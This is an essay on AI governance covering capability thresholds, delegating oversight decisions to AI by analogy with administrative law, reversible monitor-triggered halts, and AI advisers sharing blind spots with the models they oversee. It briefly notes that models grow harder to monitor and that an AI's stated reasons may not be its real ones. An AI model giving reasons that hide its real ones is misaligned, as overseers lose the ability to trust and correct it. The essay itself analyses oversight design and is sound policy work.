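OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a company passes each threshold. Unlike much of the recent debate, the proposal doesn't depend on naming a particular danger. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and lower is better. Such a threshold could stop a company before anyone knew what the next model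 might do wrong. It could also miss dangers that come from new tools or later training, which is one reason to use other tests too, as OpenAI proposes.

### What administrative law teaches

If human agreement is the slowest stage of the response, a government might let AI make some decisions. Legislatures have long faced a similar choice about delegating to expert agencies. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) points out that agencies know more than their overseers but may drift from their public purpose, for example by serving the industry they regulate. Close supervision limits this drift but wastes the agencies' expertise.

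American law deals with this partly by limiting what Congress can hand over to agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit about questions of great importance. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. A company might let an AI system research and propose the level of ability at which a model needs stricter testing, while an accountable person decides whether to accept the proposal. People might keep much closer control over decisions about the military use of autonomous AI.

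Courts that can't judge the science can still check whether an agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons. Agencies must also let the public comment on proposed rules, which gives the agencies local knowledge as well as legitimacy. Caputo proposes that AI systems also give reasons and respond to public comments. He hopes researchers will be able to examine an AI system's reasoning more thoroughly than anyone can examine an official's.

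That hope now looks less secure. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, and wants monitorability to be the main test at the first threshold. If reviewers can't tell whether an AI system's stated reasons are its real ones, requiring it to give reasons offers much less protection than the same requirement does in court.

The safeguards also take time. American officials took three years to revise one air-pollution limit, and the queue allows about 16 weeks. A government could save time by letting AI act, but only in temporary ways that people can reverse. For example, it might let a monitoring system halt the rollout of new software for two weeks if the system found something unexplained, and require officials to review the halt before extending it. A false alarm would delay the software by two weeks. This wouldn't work for irreversible responses, such as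 destroying a laboratory's only samples.

Searching for unknown dangers is easier to delegate to AI than responding to them. Caputo suggests that AI could decide where a company's testers should look, since it may be less biased than people about where risks come from. Testers would still need to explain large changes in their priorities to a human manager. A misdirected search wastes money and may miss a danger, but it doesn't commit anyone to a decision.

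### Advisers with the same blind spots

An AI adviser may miss the same problems as the AI systems it oversees. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a second model may add little. Suppose 100 new hazards appear and the AI adviser misses ten. If a second AI system also misses ten, and eight are the same, those eight remain unnoticed. Suppose instead that the second reviewer is a panel of people who are less accurate and miss 40 of the 100. If their mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, they would find six of the adviser's ten and leave only four unnoticed.

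This objection is much stronger against replacing human reviewers with AI than against adding an AI adviser to an existing system, since the adviser can find hazards everyone else has missed. Courts and legislatures are a useful model because their members have different training and incentives from an agency's staff. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the same variety inside AI companies, if they get enough access. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies are admitting evaluators but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

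People are not fully independent reviewers either, because models may have learned some of their blind spots from human writing. A government can reduce this problem by collecting evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's theory of what might go wrong, such as air and water measurements, public complaints and records of machines behaving oddly.
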